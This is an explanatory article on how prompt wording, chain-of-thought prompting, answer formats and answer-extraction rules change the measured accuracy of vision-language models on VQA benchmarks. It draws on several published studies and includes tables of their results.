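# How Prompting Changes the Measured Accuracy of Vision-Language Models

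## Background: how a vision-language model is scored

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers usually test such a model with visual question answering (VQA). They give it an image and a question about the image, sometimes with a list of options, and check its answer against a reference. Its accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Accuracy depends on both the model and the prompt, which is the text given with the image.

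The prompt can greatly affect a model's score. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, ran Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on WeMath, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. When prompted for only the answer, the model got 35.46 percent right. When it wrote out its reasoning ten times per problem and only the most frequent final answer counted, it got 64.25 percent. Both runs used the same problems and the same model, without retraining.

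### From an image to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are small pieces of text that the software turns into vectors of numbers. An image must also be turned into vectors before the language model can use it. Usually, a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of visual tokens, and an adapter maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. Some models also shorten the sequence at this point. The Qwen models, for instance, reduce the number of visual tokens to a quarter. The text prompt is turned into tokens too, and the language model receives the image and text tokens as one sequence, with the image first.

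The text usually starts with the question and any answer options, sometimes followed by an instruction about how to work, such as "Think step by step." It ends with an instruction about format. Sammani and colleagues ask for the answer between a pair of tags. In the step-by-step prompt for *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ask for a last line that contains the word "Answer" and a letter.

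The model returns text, which may be one letter or several paragraphs. Answer extraction turns this text into the short answer that will be scored. A simple program can find the tags and keep the text between them. If the tags are missing, Sammani and colleagues run the model again with its own reasoning in the prompt and an instruction to give only the answer. Other evaluators might instead mark the question wrong. A scoring rule then compares the short answer with the reference and returns a number between 0 and 1.

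So a model can lose a point for different reasons, which the final percentage doesn't distinguish. It may have misread the image, read it correctly but reasoned badly, or reached the right answer but written it in a form that the extraction program missed.

In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so a second run should give the same text. Sampling instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to adjusted probabilities, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. Any method that relies on a vote across runs therefore needs sampling.

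### The prompting methods

Direct prompting means instructing the model to give only the answer. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting means instructing it to write out its reasoning before the answer. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for one question and returns the most frequent final answer.

A prompt is zero-shot if it contains no solved examples and few-shot if it contains some, which are called exemplars. In active prompting, the evaluator chooses exemplars by asking the model each candidate question several times and picking the questions on which its answers differ most.

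There are many variants, and Sammani and colleagues cover a good number of them:

- Structured chain-of-thought prompting prescribes the stages of the reasoning, from breaking up the question to a final summary.
- Plan-and-solve prompting asks for a plan and then for its execution.
- Self-refinement gives the model its earlier solution and asks for a better one.
- Self-aggregation gives it several of its own solutions and asks it to combine them.
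- Describe-answer prompting has the model write a full caption of the image before it answers.
- Compositional chain-of-thought prompting asks first for a scene graph, a structured list of the relevant objects, their attributes and their relations.
- Prompt repetition states the question twice. Each token can draw only on tokens before it, so the second copy of the question can draw on the whole of the first.

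Reasoning models don't fit this scheme well because their developers trained them to write extended reasoning before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A prompt without "think step by step" may therefore not produce a direct answer.

### Accuracy, prompt effect and elicitation gap

Take a benchmark with n questions, and let s_i be the score, from 0 to 1, that model m earns on question i under prompting method p. Accuracy in percent is then

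```
A(m, p) = 100 × (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_n) / n
```

The questions, the extraction step and the scoring rule do not appear in the notation, but they have to stay fixed for two values of A to be comparable. Given a baseline method p0, usually direct prompting, and another method p1,

```
prompt effect   = A(m, p1) − A(m, p0)

elicitation gap = max A(m, p) − A(m, p0)
                  (maximum over all p in a stated set,
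                   within a stated budget)
```

The budget can be a number of model calls per question, a limit on output tokens, or an amount of money. Unlike a prompt effect, an elicitation gap cannot be negative if the set of methods includes the baseline. Adding methods or raising the budget can increase the gap but cannot reduce it, so the gap is well defined only for a stated set and budget.

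Here is an example with invented figures, for one model on 400 four-option questions.

| Method | Calls per question | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | Prompt effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, zero-shot (baseline) | 1 | 200 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Direct, few-shot | 1 | 190 | 47.5 | −2.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 230 | 57.5 | +7.5 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 10 | 250 | 62.5 | +12.5 |

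The elicitation gap over these four methods is 7.5 percentage points when each question is limited to one call, and 12.5 points when the limit is ten.

A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages, and a relative change is that difference divided by the baseline. A rise from 50 to 62.5 percent is a gain of 12.5 points, or 25 percent in relative terms. People often confuse the two. In the WeMath case, the difference is 28.79 points and the relative gain is about 81 percent; Sammani and colleagues write of "approximately a 30% increase", by which they mean points. The same point difference is a larger relative gain when the baseline is lower. A 10-point rise is a relative gain of 50 percent from a baseline of 20 percent, but only 12.5 percent from a baseline of 80 percent.

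A prompt effect is the number of answers gained minus the number lost. The 30 extra correct answers under chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting could be 30 questions that the model newly got right, or 50 newly right and 20 newly wrong. The effect can also combine the results of several changes to the prompt. The direct prompt of Yue and colleagues asks only for an option letter, while their CoT prompt asks for reasoning and prescribes a different answer format, so the reasoning may not account for all of the difference in scores.

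The elicitation gap uses the best of several noisy scores, which is likely to be partly luck. On 400 questions, an accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 points. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the method on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another. Some published scores are already maximums. Yue and colleagues, for example, run each model with both of their prompts and report the higher result.

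### What the benchmarks contain

Perception questions, such as reading a sign or judging a position, mainly require the model to see a detail correctly. Reasoning questions, such as geometry problems, require several inference steps after the model has read the image.

VQAv2 consists mainly of short questions about everyday photographs, such as what colour something is, how many there are, or what somebody is doing. It was designed to address a flaw in the first VQA dataset, where a model could often do well without the image. For example, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87 percent on those questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, therefore had workers look for a second, similar photograph that gave the same question a different answer. The workers found none for 22 percent of the questions, but the resulting dataset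 of about 1.1 million image-question pairs was still much more balanced.

TextVQA tests how well a model reads text in images. In *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019), Singh, Natarajan and colleagues collected 45,336 questions about images from categories that tend to contain text, such as billboards and traffic signs. A typical question is which brand of crayons a photograph shows. RealWorldQA, a benchmark from xAI, tests perception, especially spatial understanding.

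*OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) contains 14,055 questions that need a fact not in the picture. For example, one asks which American president is associated with the teddy bear shown. Its successor, *A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022), has about 25,000 questions and relies more on common sense. Schwenk and colleagues required question writers to go beyond recognizing an object, and they describe the benchmark as a test of reasoning, whereas Sammani and colleagues class it as perception only. Both descriptions are defensible, since a question can require background knowledge and still take just one short step once the model has identified the scene. A benchmark's label is therefore a poor guide to whether written reasoning should help.

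The remaining benchmarks resemble school and university exams. *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, which has about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, with lectures and explanations attached to the answers. MMMU has 11,500 college-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, and its images include charts, maps and chemical structures. WeMath tests mathematical reasoning and LogicVista tests logical reasoning, both with multiple-choice questions.

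MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU. Yue and colleagues first gave the MMMU questions, without the images, to four text-only language models, ten times each, and removed every question that at least three of the models usually got right. They then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The remaining 1,730 questions come in two forms, one with the question as ordinary text and one with the whole question inside a screenshot or photograph. The MMMU-Pro score is the average over the two forms.

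### Scoring an answer

A multiple-choice question earns 1 if the model's letter matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a model can gain points by guessing. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Yue and colleagues report a random-guessing accuracy of 24.9 percent for the four-option form of their questions and 12.8 percent for the form with up to ten options. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses evenly among c options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/c. With four options, the 50 percent in the invented example corresponds to knowing a third of the answers, and 62.5 percent to knowing half. This is only a rough correction because real models can often rule out an option or two.

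Free-text answers need a different rule, because people themselves disagree: one person writes "white" and another "off-white". For the original VQA dataset, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected ten human answers per question and gave credit by agreement:

```
score = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)
```

The evaluation code averages this score over all ten ways of leaving one person out, which keeps machine scores comparable with human ones. If three of the ten people gave the model's answer, then in three of the ten cases the person left out is one of them, so two matches remain and the score is 2/3. In the other seven cases the score is 1, so the average is 0.9. Similarly, one match scores 0.3, two score 0.6, and four or more score 1. If ten people give ten different answers, no reply can score above 0.3, so it may be impossible for any model to reach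 100 percent.

VQAv2 uses this rule, and TextVQA also has ten human answers per question. OK-VQA has only five, so Marino and colleagues count each one twice, which means an answer gets full marks if two people gave it. They also reduce words to their stems so that a plural can match a singular.

Free-text questions also have a guessing floor, which depends on how the answers are distributed. Answering "yes" to everything scores 24.04 percent on VQAv2, about the same as random guessing on four-option multiple choice. A constant answer should score very low on OK-VQA, because Marino and colleagues removed questions until no answer was the most common response to more than five questions.

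Before comparing the model's answer with the human answers, the code standardizes the text of both. The steps listed in VQA's *Results Format Overview* include lower-casing, turning number words into digits, and removing articles and most punctuation. The resulting strings must be identical to match. Agrawal and colleagues rejected looser similarity measures because these tend to group words such as "left" and "right", whose difference matters in a test of vision.

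The rule also rejects many reasonable replies. Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023), in *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, give the example "Where are these animals found?", for which "Africa" counts as correct and "wild" does not. A full sentence containing "Africa" would also fail unless the extraction step shortened it first. Schwenk and colleagues provide both four options and ten free-text answers for the questions in A-OKVQA, so a model that tends to reply in sentences could pick the right letter in the multiple-choice setting and score zero on the same question in the free-text setting.

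## Question wording, answer format and answer extraction

After choosing a model and a benchmark, an evaluator must still choose a template, which is the fixed text around each question, and an option layout, which is how the prompt labels and arranges the answer choices. The evaluator also needs a format instruction and a rule for extracting the answer from each reply. All four can change the model's score, even though none should change its visual or reasoning ability.

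### How a correct answer scores zero

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly, and the extraction rule can read 60 percent of its outputs. This second figure is the parse rate. If the two are independent and unreadable outputs count as wrong, then

```
measured accuracy = P(correct) × P(readable)
                  = 0.70 × 0.60
                  = 0.42
```

The measured score is 42 percent, 28 points below the share of correct answers. This figure rests on the simplifying assumption that whether an output is readable is independent of whether its answer is correct. With the same rates of correct answers and readable outputs, the score could be as low as 30 percent if every unreadable output held a correct answer, or as high as 60 percent if every readable output did.

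Some evaluators drop unreadable outputs and compute accuracy on the rest. This gives the right figure if whether an output is readable is independent of whether its answer is correct. For example, if 60% of outputs are readable and 42% are both readable and correct, accuracy is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. But if a model's unreadable outputs occur mostly on hard questions, dropping them overstates its accuracy.

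Parse failures can also reverse the sign of a prompt's measured effect. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly with direct prompting and 70 percent with CoT prompting, but the evaluator can read every direct output and only 60 percent of the CoT outputs. If unreadable outputs count as wrong and readability doesn't depend on correctness, the measured CoT accuracy is 42 percent, and a 10-point gain is recorded as an 18-point loss.

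Parse rates this low do occur with recent models. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning about medical images, reports multiple-choice parse rates of 100 percent for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, 61.06 percent for GLM-4.6V-Flash, and 15.97 percent for the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision. HuatuoGPT-Vision therefore could not have scored above 16 percent, however well it interpreted the images. When the task called for a number instead of a letter, the parse rate fell to 10.91 percent for GLM-4.6V-Flash, to zero for HuatuoGPT-Vision, and from 98.53 to 70.21 percent for Med3DVLM. So a parse rate measured on one answer format doesn't carry over to another.

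### Templates and verbose answers in 2023

Awal and colleagues report an early and extreme case. They tested models from around 2023 with at most seven zero-shot templates per model, two of which asked for reasoning. The other five were the bare question, the question after a short instruction to answer it, and three versions of a "Question: ... Answer:" form.

Most models differed by 2 to 3 points between their best and worst templates. However, OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 with the language model OPT both fell to 0 percent on templates without the "Question: ... Answer:" form. OPT was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it probably needed the word "Answer:" as a cue. Blind guessing usually scores above zero, so these zeros are almost no evidence of how well the models process images.

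The extraction step mattered even more. Awal and colleagues first scored the free-text answers to A-OKVQA by string matching. They then had Zephyr-7B, a small language model, shorten each reply to a few words before the same matching. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | String matching alone | After extraction by Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with Flan-T5 XXL | 50.28 | 53.17 |
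| BLIP-2 with OPT 6.7B | 38.24 | 44.46 |
| Kosmos-2 | 13.73 | 39.67 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.38 | 50.71 |

LLaVA tended to answer in sentences, such as "The white substance is icing", which string matching rejects. BLIP-2 already gave short answers and gained much less from answer extraction. LLaVA was 49.9 points behind the better BLIP-2 model before extraction and 2.5 points behind afterwards.

Answer extraction also removed much of Kosmos-2's apparent sensitivity to templates. Its reported spread across templates, which seems to be a variance, fell from 74.08 to 1.42. Some templates had produced longer replies than others, and the matching rule penalized length. The same problem may also have lowered the near-zero TextVQA scores in an exemplar study, discussed in the section on worked examples.

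Newer models often keep to a requested format, as the Qwen3-VL parse rates show, but evaluators still can't assume that a model will, given the GLM and HuatuoGPT figures.

### Sixty-one prompts for the same questions

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) ran the broadest test of wording in *Promptception*. They wrote 61 prompts in 15 categories and tested them on ten models, all released by the end of 2024. Some prompts changed the option labels, the position of the instruction, or the format of the whole question, for example to JSON. Others contained typos, asked for step-by-step reasoning, assigned a role, threatened a penalty or offered a tip. The baseline prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly."

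The study used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar, with 1,500 questions about single images; MMMU-Pro, mainly in its four-option form; and MVBench, with 4,000 questions about videos. It tested Llama-3.2 and Molmo only on MMStar. To save money, it tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on only 100 of the videos, so small differences in their MVBench scores mean little. All prompts were zero-shot.

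Two of the 61 prompts were only for video. This is how accuracy on MMStar varied over the other 59, in percent:

| Model | Baseline | Lowest | Highest | Lowest-scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.5 | 56.7 | 61.7 | AI-assistant persona, in one paragraph |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.0 | 50.9 | 59.4 | Extra options such as "Not sure" |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 52.9 | 40.3 | 55.5 | Compare two lines of reasoning |
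| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.7 | 44.1 | 51.5 | Compare two lines of reasoning |
| Molmo-7B | 55.9 | 34.1 | 56.7 | Extra options such as "Not sure" |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0 | 28.7 | 51.3 | Act as a seasoned politician |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5 | 51.1 | 63.1 | Compare two lines of reasoning |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5 | 59.5 | 69.6 | Compare two lines of reasoning |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 28.3 | 64.8 | Act as a careless student |
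| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5 | 20.1 | 63.1 | Act as a careless student |

The open models' best scores are mostly close to their baselines, while their worst are often far below. With their best prompts, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored more than 11 points above the baseline. Their very low minimums come from a prompt that told them to be careless, so making mistakes was following the instruction. Without that prompt, GPT-4o's lowest score is 47.1 percent and Gemini's is 50.5 percent.

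For the two proprietary models, the ordinary prompt choice that mattered most was whether the model had room to write before answering. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 52.7 percent when asked to respond only with the letter and 66.2 percent when asked to put the answer in a set form on the last line. The second prompt allows reasoning without mentioning it, and an explicit request to think step by step scored almost the same, at 66.5 percent. An evaluator who adds "respond only with the letter" to make parsing easier is therefore also choosing direct prompting.

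Many of the largest accuracy drops in open models came from models copying text from the prompt into their answers. Prompts often used `$LETTER` as a placeholder for the option letter, and some models returned the placeholder instead of a letter. MiniCPM-V 2.6 did this on the prompt about two lines of reasoning and lost 12.6 points on MMStar. InternVL2.5-1B did the same and lost 21.3 points when asked to act as a politician. On a video prompt that threatened penalties for bad formatting, the same model copied part of the threat into its answer and lost 23.1 points. Molmo lost 20.5 points when the prompt ended with the stray string "A/A/A/A", which it repeated.

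Molmo did worst with a prompt that added three options, including "Not sure" and "Evidence not sufficient to answer", because it often picked one of them. The extraction rule can extract these answers correctly, but they score zero because the benchmark gives no credit for abstaining.

Typos in the baseline instruction made little difference on MMStar. Accuracy changed by at most 1 point for seven of the eight open models, while the eighth, InternVL2.5-1B, lost 3.5 points. GPT-4o lost 1.4 points, and Gemini didn't change. Ismithdeen and colleagues advise against poor wording for open models, but these figures only weakly support that advice.

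The effect of option layout depended on the model and the benchmark, and no layout was best in every case. Changing the labels from "A." to "(A)" raised Gemini's MMStar score by 3.3 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 1.9. The same change raised the scores of all three InternVL models by 2.5 to 2.7 points on MVBench but by no more than 0.4 on MMStar. Putting "Question:" before the question raised Qwen2-VL's MMStar score by 3.4 points.

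### Open and proprietary models

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to prompts than open models, probably because their developers trained them more heavily to follow instructions. The standard deviation of accuracy within a category of prompts exceeded their threshold of 0.78 points in all 15 categories for the two proprietary models, and in six for most of the open models. Open models did better with short, direct prompts and worse with JSON or long instructions. Proprietary models handled complex formats and scored above the baseline with most prompts.

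The contrast holds for the mid-sized open models, but the two groups overlap. InternVL2.5-1B and Molmo each varied by 22.6 points on MMStar, more than GPT-4o's 17.7 points when the careless-student prompt is left out. Ismithdeen and colleagues also excluded any score below 80 percent of the baseline when they averaged prompt results over the open models, so those averages omit the copying failures.

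Their prompts also differed between the two groups. The appendix gives two alternative endings for 29 of the 61 prompts, including those for step-by-step reasoning. One says to respond only with the letter, and the other asks for the answer on the last line. Judging by the models' replies and the order of the endings, the open models got the first, so they were told to think step by step and then write only a letter. That is not really a fair test of written reasoning. One prompt did ask every model for the answer on the last line, and the open models generally didn't gain from it, but it didn't ask them to reason.

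GPT-4o sometimes refused to answer, more often when the prompt contained a dollar sign, so Ismithdeen and colleagues removed the sign from its prompts. They excluded its remaining refusals from the accuracy calculation but counted other unreadable replies as wrong.

Later evidence suggests that wording still shifts scores by a few points. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial visualization, compares two chain-of-thought templates. Switching between them changed accuracy by 0.29 points for GPT-4o, 2.12 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 4.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is as large as many published gaps between models.

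### Choosing an option or judging each one

In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models in two answer formats on NegBench, a benchmark about negation. The models first answered the usual multiple-choice questions, then answered a separate yes/no question about each option. Gu and colleagues combined the yes/no answers into a joint score, which is high only if the model accepts the correct option and rejects all the others.

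On NegBench questions about COCO photographs, InternVL-3.0-8B scored 93.19 percent when choosing an option but 54.13 percent on the joint measure. Qwen2.0-VL-7B scored 69.68 and 20.87 percent, respectively. Some drop is expected because the joint measure is stricter. A model can pick the best of four options without being able to label the other three as false.

On a second set of photographs, the older Qwen-VL-7B-Chat scored 23.71 percent when choosing among four options, about what guessing would give, and 61.58 percent by the joint measure. Strictness can't explain this result. The model evidently had relevant knowledge that it didn't show in the multiple-choice format.

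### Four ways to extract an answer

Exact matching accepts an output only if it equals the reference after light standardization. It rarely gives credit for a wrong answer, and anyone can reproduce it. But it rejects most correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so it suits models that reliably reply with a letter or a word. Other models can score very low, as LLaVA did at 0.38 percent.

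Rule-based extraction searches a longer output for patterns such as "the answer is B" or a letter in brackets. It repairs predictable variations, but the result depends on the rule. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, measured how much. They tested text-only reasoning models, so the exact figures may not carry over to images, but the extraction problem is the same. This is how three models scored on MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam benchmark with up to ten options, in percent:

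| Extraction method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few fixed phrases such as "The answer is" | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Letter in brackets near the end | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| Longer list of answer phrases | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Evaluation toolkit's own rule for MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Second request, ending in "Answer:" | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

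Qwen3-32B's measured accuracy varies by more than 60 points depending on the answer-extraction method, probably partly because Jo and colleagues wrote several of the rules for a four-option benchmark, so those rules look only for the letters A to D. The choice of rule can also change how the models rank. With the strictest rule, the 8B model scores slightly higher than the 32B model. With another rule, which required changing the prompt so that answers came in a set format, the 14B model scores 59.5 percent and the 32B model 52.6 percent.

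Extraction rules can also return an answer that the model didn't give. In one output, the model wrote the text of its chosen option instead of the letter. That text contained the unit "C", so the rule that takes the last capital letter returned option C. Questions that ask which statement is *not* correct can cause similar errors, because a rule that searches for "correct" may return an option that the model rejected. If the model changes its answer partway through, the result depends on whether the rule takes the first match or the last.

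Another way to extract an answer is to send the model its own output in a second request and ask for the answer alone. Jo and colleagues added the prefix "Answer:" and, for questions with options, could compare the model's probabilities for each option. On MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro, this beat each model's best extraction rule by 1.2 to 5.0 points. It also ranked the Qwen3 models in order of size, which none of the rules had done. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier order was an artefact, which is plausible, though a larger model isn't necessarily better on every benchmark.

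The second request gets an answer from outputs that are unfinished or in an unusual format. On MMLU, between 2.8 and 6.8 percent of outputs hit the length limit before the reasoning ended. But the final answer may be one the model hadn't reached in its reasoning, or may even contradict what it wrote. Choosing the most probable option always yields a letter, so some unfinished outputs will be marked correct by luck. The method also requires an extra model call per question.

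The model that handles this second request can change the score. R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 68.8 percent on MMLU when it finished its own answers and 72.5 percent when Qwen3-8B finished them. The extra 3.7 points may have come partly from Qwen3-8B's own knowledge. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for both steps, which avoids this problem.

The most flexible extraction method is to have a separate language model read the output and return the answer. It can turn "They are surfing on a wave" into "surfing", which no short list of patterns would do reliably. But it may also supply an answer of its own. In one of the worked examples that Awal and colleagues gave their extractor, the question is why somebody might visit a place. The long reply lists shopping, dining, socializing and attending events, and the short answer is "shopping". Nothing in the long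 reply singles out shopping, but after extraction the original model can get full credit for it.

The extractor's instructions therefore matter. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) forbids the extractor from solving the question again, inferring a missing answer or correcting the reasoning, and it counts ambiguous outputs as invalid. *LEMON* (2026) first uses a rule to look for a letter, then has GPT-4o infer the "most probable choice" if the rule finds no match. Ismithdeen and colleagues used a similar two-stage procedure with GPT-4o mini. VISTA-Bench's stricter instructions will miss some answers that a human reader would understand, but inferring the most probable choice may credit a model with a definite answer when it hadn't settled on one.

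A language model that also judges correctness can introduce much larger errors. Jo and colleagues had several models grade free-text answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. One grader put Qwen3-32B's accuracy at 3.1 percent and another put it at 93.9 percent, while string matching after a second request gave 55.3 percent. A human check of 100 samples confirmed that the stricter grader marked correct answers wrong and the more lenient one accepted wrong answers. It is safer to have the language model only extract a short answer and to use a fixed rule to compare it with the reference.

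### Checks that expose a format failure

The easiest check is to report the parse rate for each model and each prompt. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports average rates of 99.33 percent for proprietary models and 95.07 percent for open ones, and concludes that formatting isn't a meaningful source of failures. That holds for most of its models, but the average hides Llama-4-Maverick's rate of only 77.14 percent. If that model's measured accuracy were 40 percent and parse failures were independent of correctness, its actual accuracy would be about 52 percent.

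A high parse rate doesn't prove that the rule extracted the answers the model gave, since reading the unit "C" as an option also counted as a successful parse. Somebody therefore has to compare a random sample of outputs with the extracted answers, without looking at the reference answers. If a sample of 100 outputs contains no extraction errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent.

The sample of outputs checked by hand should include every model and every type of prompt. Ismithdeen and colleagues did such a check for two models and found that the extracted letter matched a human reading in 99.7 percent of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3 percent for GPT-4o. These figures are reassuring for those two models but are weaker evidence about InternVL2.5-1B or Molmo, which produced most of the strange replies. Some outputs consist only of `$LETTER`, and reading even a few of them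 would reveal the problem.

The last check is to score the saved outputs again with a second extractor, which requires no new answers from the model under test. *SpatialViz-Bench* provides a useful example. Several open models scored lower with CoT prompting than with direct prompting, and longer outputs might simply have been harder to parse. Rescoring three models with a second rule gave these changes in accuracy, in points:

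| Model | CoT effect, first rule | CoT effect, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL-VL-1.5-2B | −8.22 | −7.29 |
| Deepseek-VL2-3B | −5.18 | −5.01 |
| Kimi-VL-16B | −8.47 | −9.66 |

The *SpatialViz-Bench* results barely depend on the extraction rule, so a quirk of one pattern can't explain the losses. However, both extractors search for patterns and would miss an answer that the model never stated as a letter. Asking the model again for its answer, or using a language model to extract it, would have been a more independent check. A format-matched control, described in the section on self-consistency, deals with the same problem at the prompting stage.

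## Asking for step-by-step reasoning: where it raises accuracy and where it lowers it

An evaluator who can reliably extract a model's final answers can test whether the model is more accurate when it writes out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning usually raises recent models' accuracy in mathematics and logic, often by ten points or more, but usually lowers it by a few points on questions that mainly require looking carefully at the image. Several earlier studies reached more negative conclusions, partly because of the questions they used and partly because some of their models did not follow the instruction to reason step by step.

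### The prompts

For direct prompting on a multiple-choice question, Sammani and colleagues give the model only the question, the options and "Answer the question by providing the correct option's letter from the given choices", with a request to put the letter between answer tags. The other methods add one of these instructions:

| Method | Added instruction | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | "Think step by step." | 1 |
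| Structured CoT | Four numbered steps: "Understand the question and break it down into independent concepts and components"; outline what is relevant to each; "Apply logical reasoning to derive conclusions", explaining every step; summarize the main points | 1 |
| Plan-and-solve | "First understand the question and devise a plan to solve the question", and afterwards carry out that plan step by step | 1 |
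| Describe-answer | "Describe this image in full detail", with all objects, their attributes and how they relate | 2 |
| Compositional CoT | "generate a scene graph in JSON format" that lists the objects, attributes and relationships relevant to the question | 2 |

In the single-call methods, the model writes its reasoning and its answer in the same output. Describe-answer and compositional CoT prompting use two calls. In the first, the model writes only the description or the scene graph. The second gives it the image, the question and that text, and tells it to "Answer only with the option's letter from the given choices directly." This instruction leaves the model no room to write out reasoning between the description or scene graph and its answer.

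Other studies word the same two requests differently. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "Please directly provide the final answer without any other output" for direct answers and "Please generate a step-by-step answer, include all your intermediate reasoning process" for reasoning. Awal and colleagues took "Let's think step-by-step" from earlier work on text-only models.

### One question under three prompts

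In an invented example, a picture shows triangle PQR with the angle at P labeled 50° and the angle at Q labeled 60°. One side extends past R, and the exterior angle at R is labeled x. The question asks for x, and the options are (A) 70°, (B) 110°, (C) 120° and (D) 130°.

With direct prompting, the model returns one letter, so it has to read both labels, find the third angle and subtract it from 180° before it produces any text. A model that stops one step early will choose A, the angle inside the triangle.

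With zero-shot CoT prompting, the model might write that the labelled angles are 50° and 60°, that the third angle must be 70°, and that x and the third angle form a straight line, so x is 110°. It then answers B. The "70°" it wrote becomes part of its input, so the next step can use that number directly.

With compositional CoT prompting, the first call might list the triangle, the extended side, the three angles marked 50°, 60° and x, and the position of x outside the triangle at R. The second call returns only a letter. The labels are now available as text, but the model still has to do both arithmetic steps without writing them out.

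None of these methods corrects a misread label. A model that reads 50° as 80° can make no reasoning errors and still get the wrong answer. CoT prompting would also add little if the question were only which corner is labeled 60°, because there would be no intermediate result to write down.

### Thirteen models with and without written reasoning

Sammani and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing nine prompting methods on 13 open, instruction-tuned models. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, four of Qwen3-VL, four of InternVL3.5 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two of Molmo2 from the Allen Institute for AI. They limited each output to 1,024 tokens and used greedy decoding for methods that need only one chain of thought. The experiments cost about $6,000.

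The direct and CoT prompts in this study differ only by the four words "Think step by step". Because both use the same format instruction, and a second request recovered answers when the tags were missing, differences in format and extraction are unlikely to explain much of the result. The running times suggest that the models followed both prompts. Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 0.1 seconds per question with direct prompting and 4.5 seconds with CoT prompting.

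This table gives accuracy in percent, first with direct prompting and then with a single chain of thought. WeMath and LogicVista contain mainly reasoning questions, and RealWorldQA contains mainly perception questions.

| Model | WeMath | LogicVista | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 → 65.4 | 39.1 → 38.2 | 70.2 → 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 65.8 → 74.3 | 44.9 → 56.0 | 71.2 → 66.8 |
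| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.0 → 73.1 | 47.5 → 56.0 | 69.7 → 67.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.5 → 55.9 | 32.6 → 38.0 | 65.1 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.2 → 71.6 | 40.9 → 57.6 | 71.8 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.8 → 74.4 | 40.6 → 55.1 | 69.5 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.0 → 79.4 | 44.4 → 66.5 | 77.3 → 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 48.5 → 57.7 | 31.3 → 40.6 | 60.7 → 59.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 56.2 → 70.2 | 37.7 → 50.5 | 66.0 → 51.6 |
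| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.3 → 69.5 | 38.4 → 48.9 | 64.2 → 54.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.8 → 74.0 | 44.6 → 56.0 | 73.7 → 72.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 45.5 → 52.5 | 35.5 → 42.2 | 73.3 → 64.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 53.8 → 57.2 | 35.7 → 42.0 | 75.3 → 71.5 |

On WeMath, all 13 models scored higher with chain-of-thought prompting, by 10.0 points on average, although the gain for Qwen2.5-VL-72B was close to zero. On LogicVista, 12 models improved, and the average gain was 10.3 points. On RealWorldQA, 12 models lost accuracy, and the average loss was 4.4 points.

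Some of the individual losses could be due to chance, since a two-point drop on RealWorldQA's 765 questions is about 15 answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for the consistency of the losses. If CoT prompting made no difference and the 13 models were independent, 12 or more would lose accuracy in about one in 600 studies. The actual evidence is weaker because several models come from the same family and all of them answered the same questions, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

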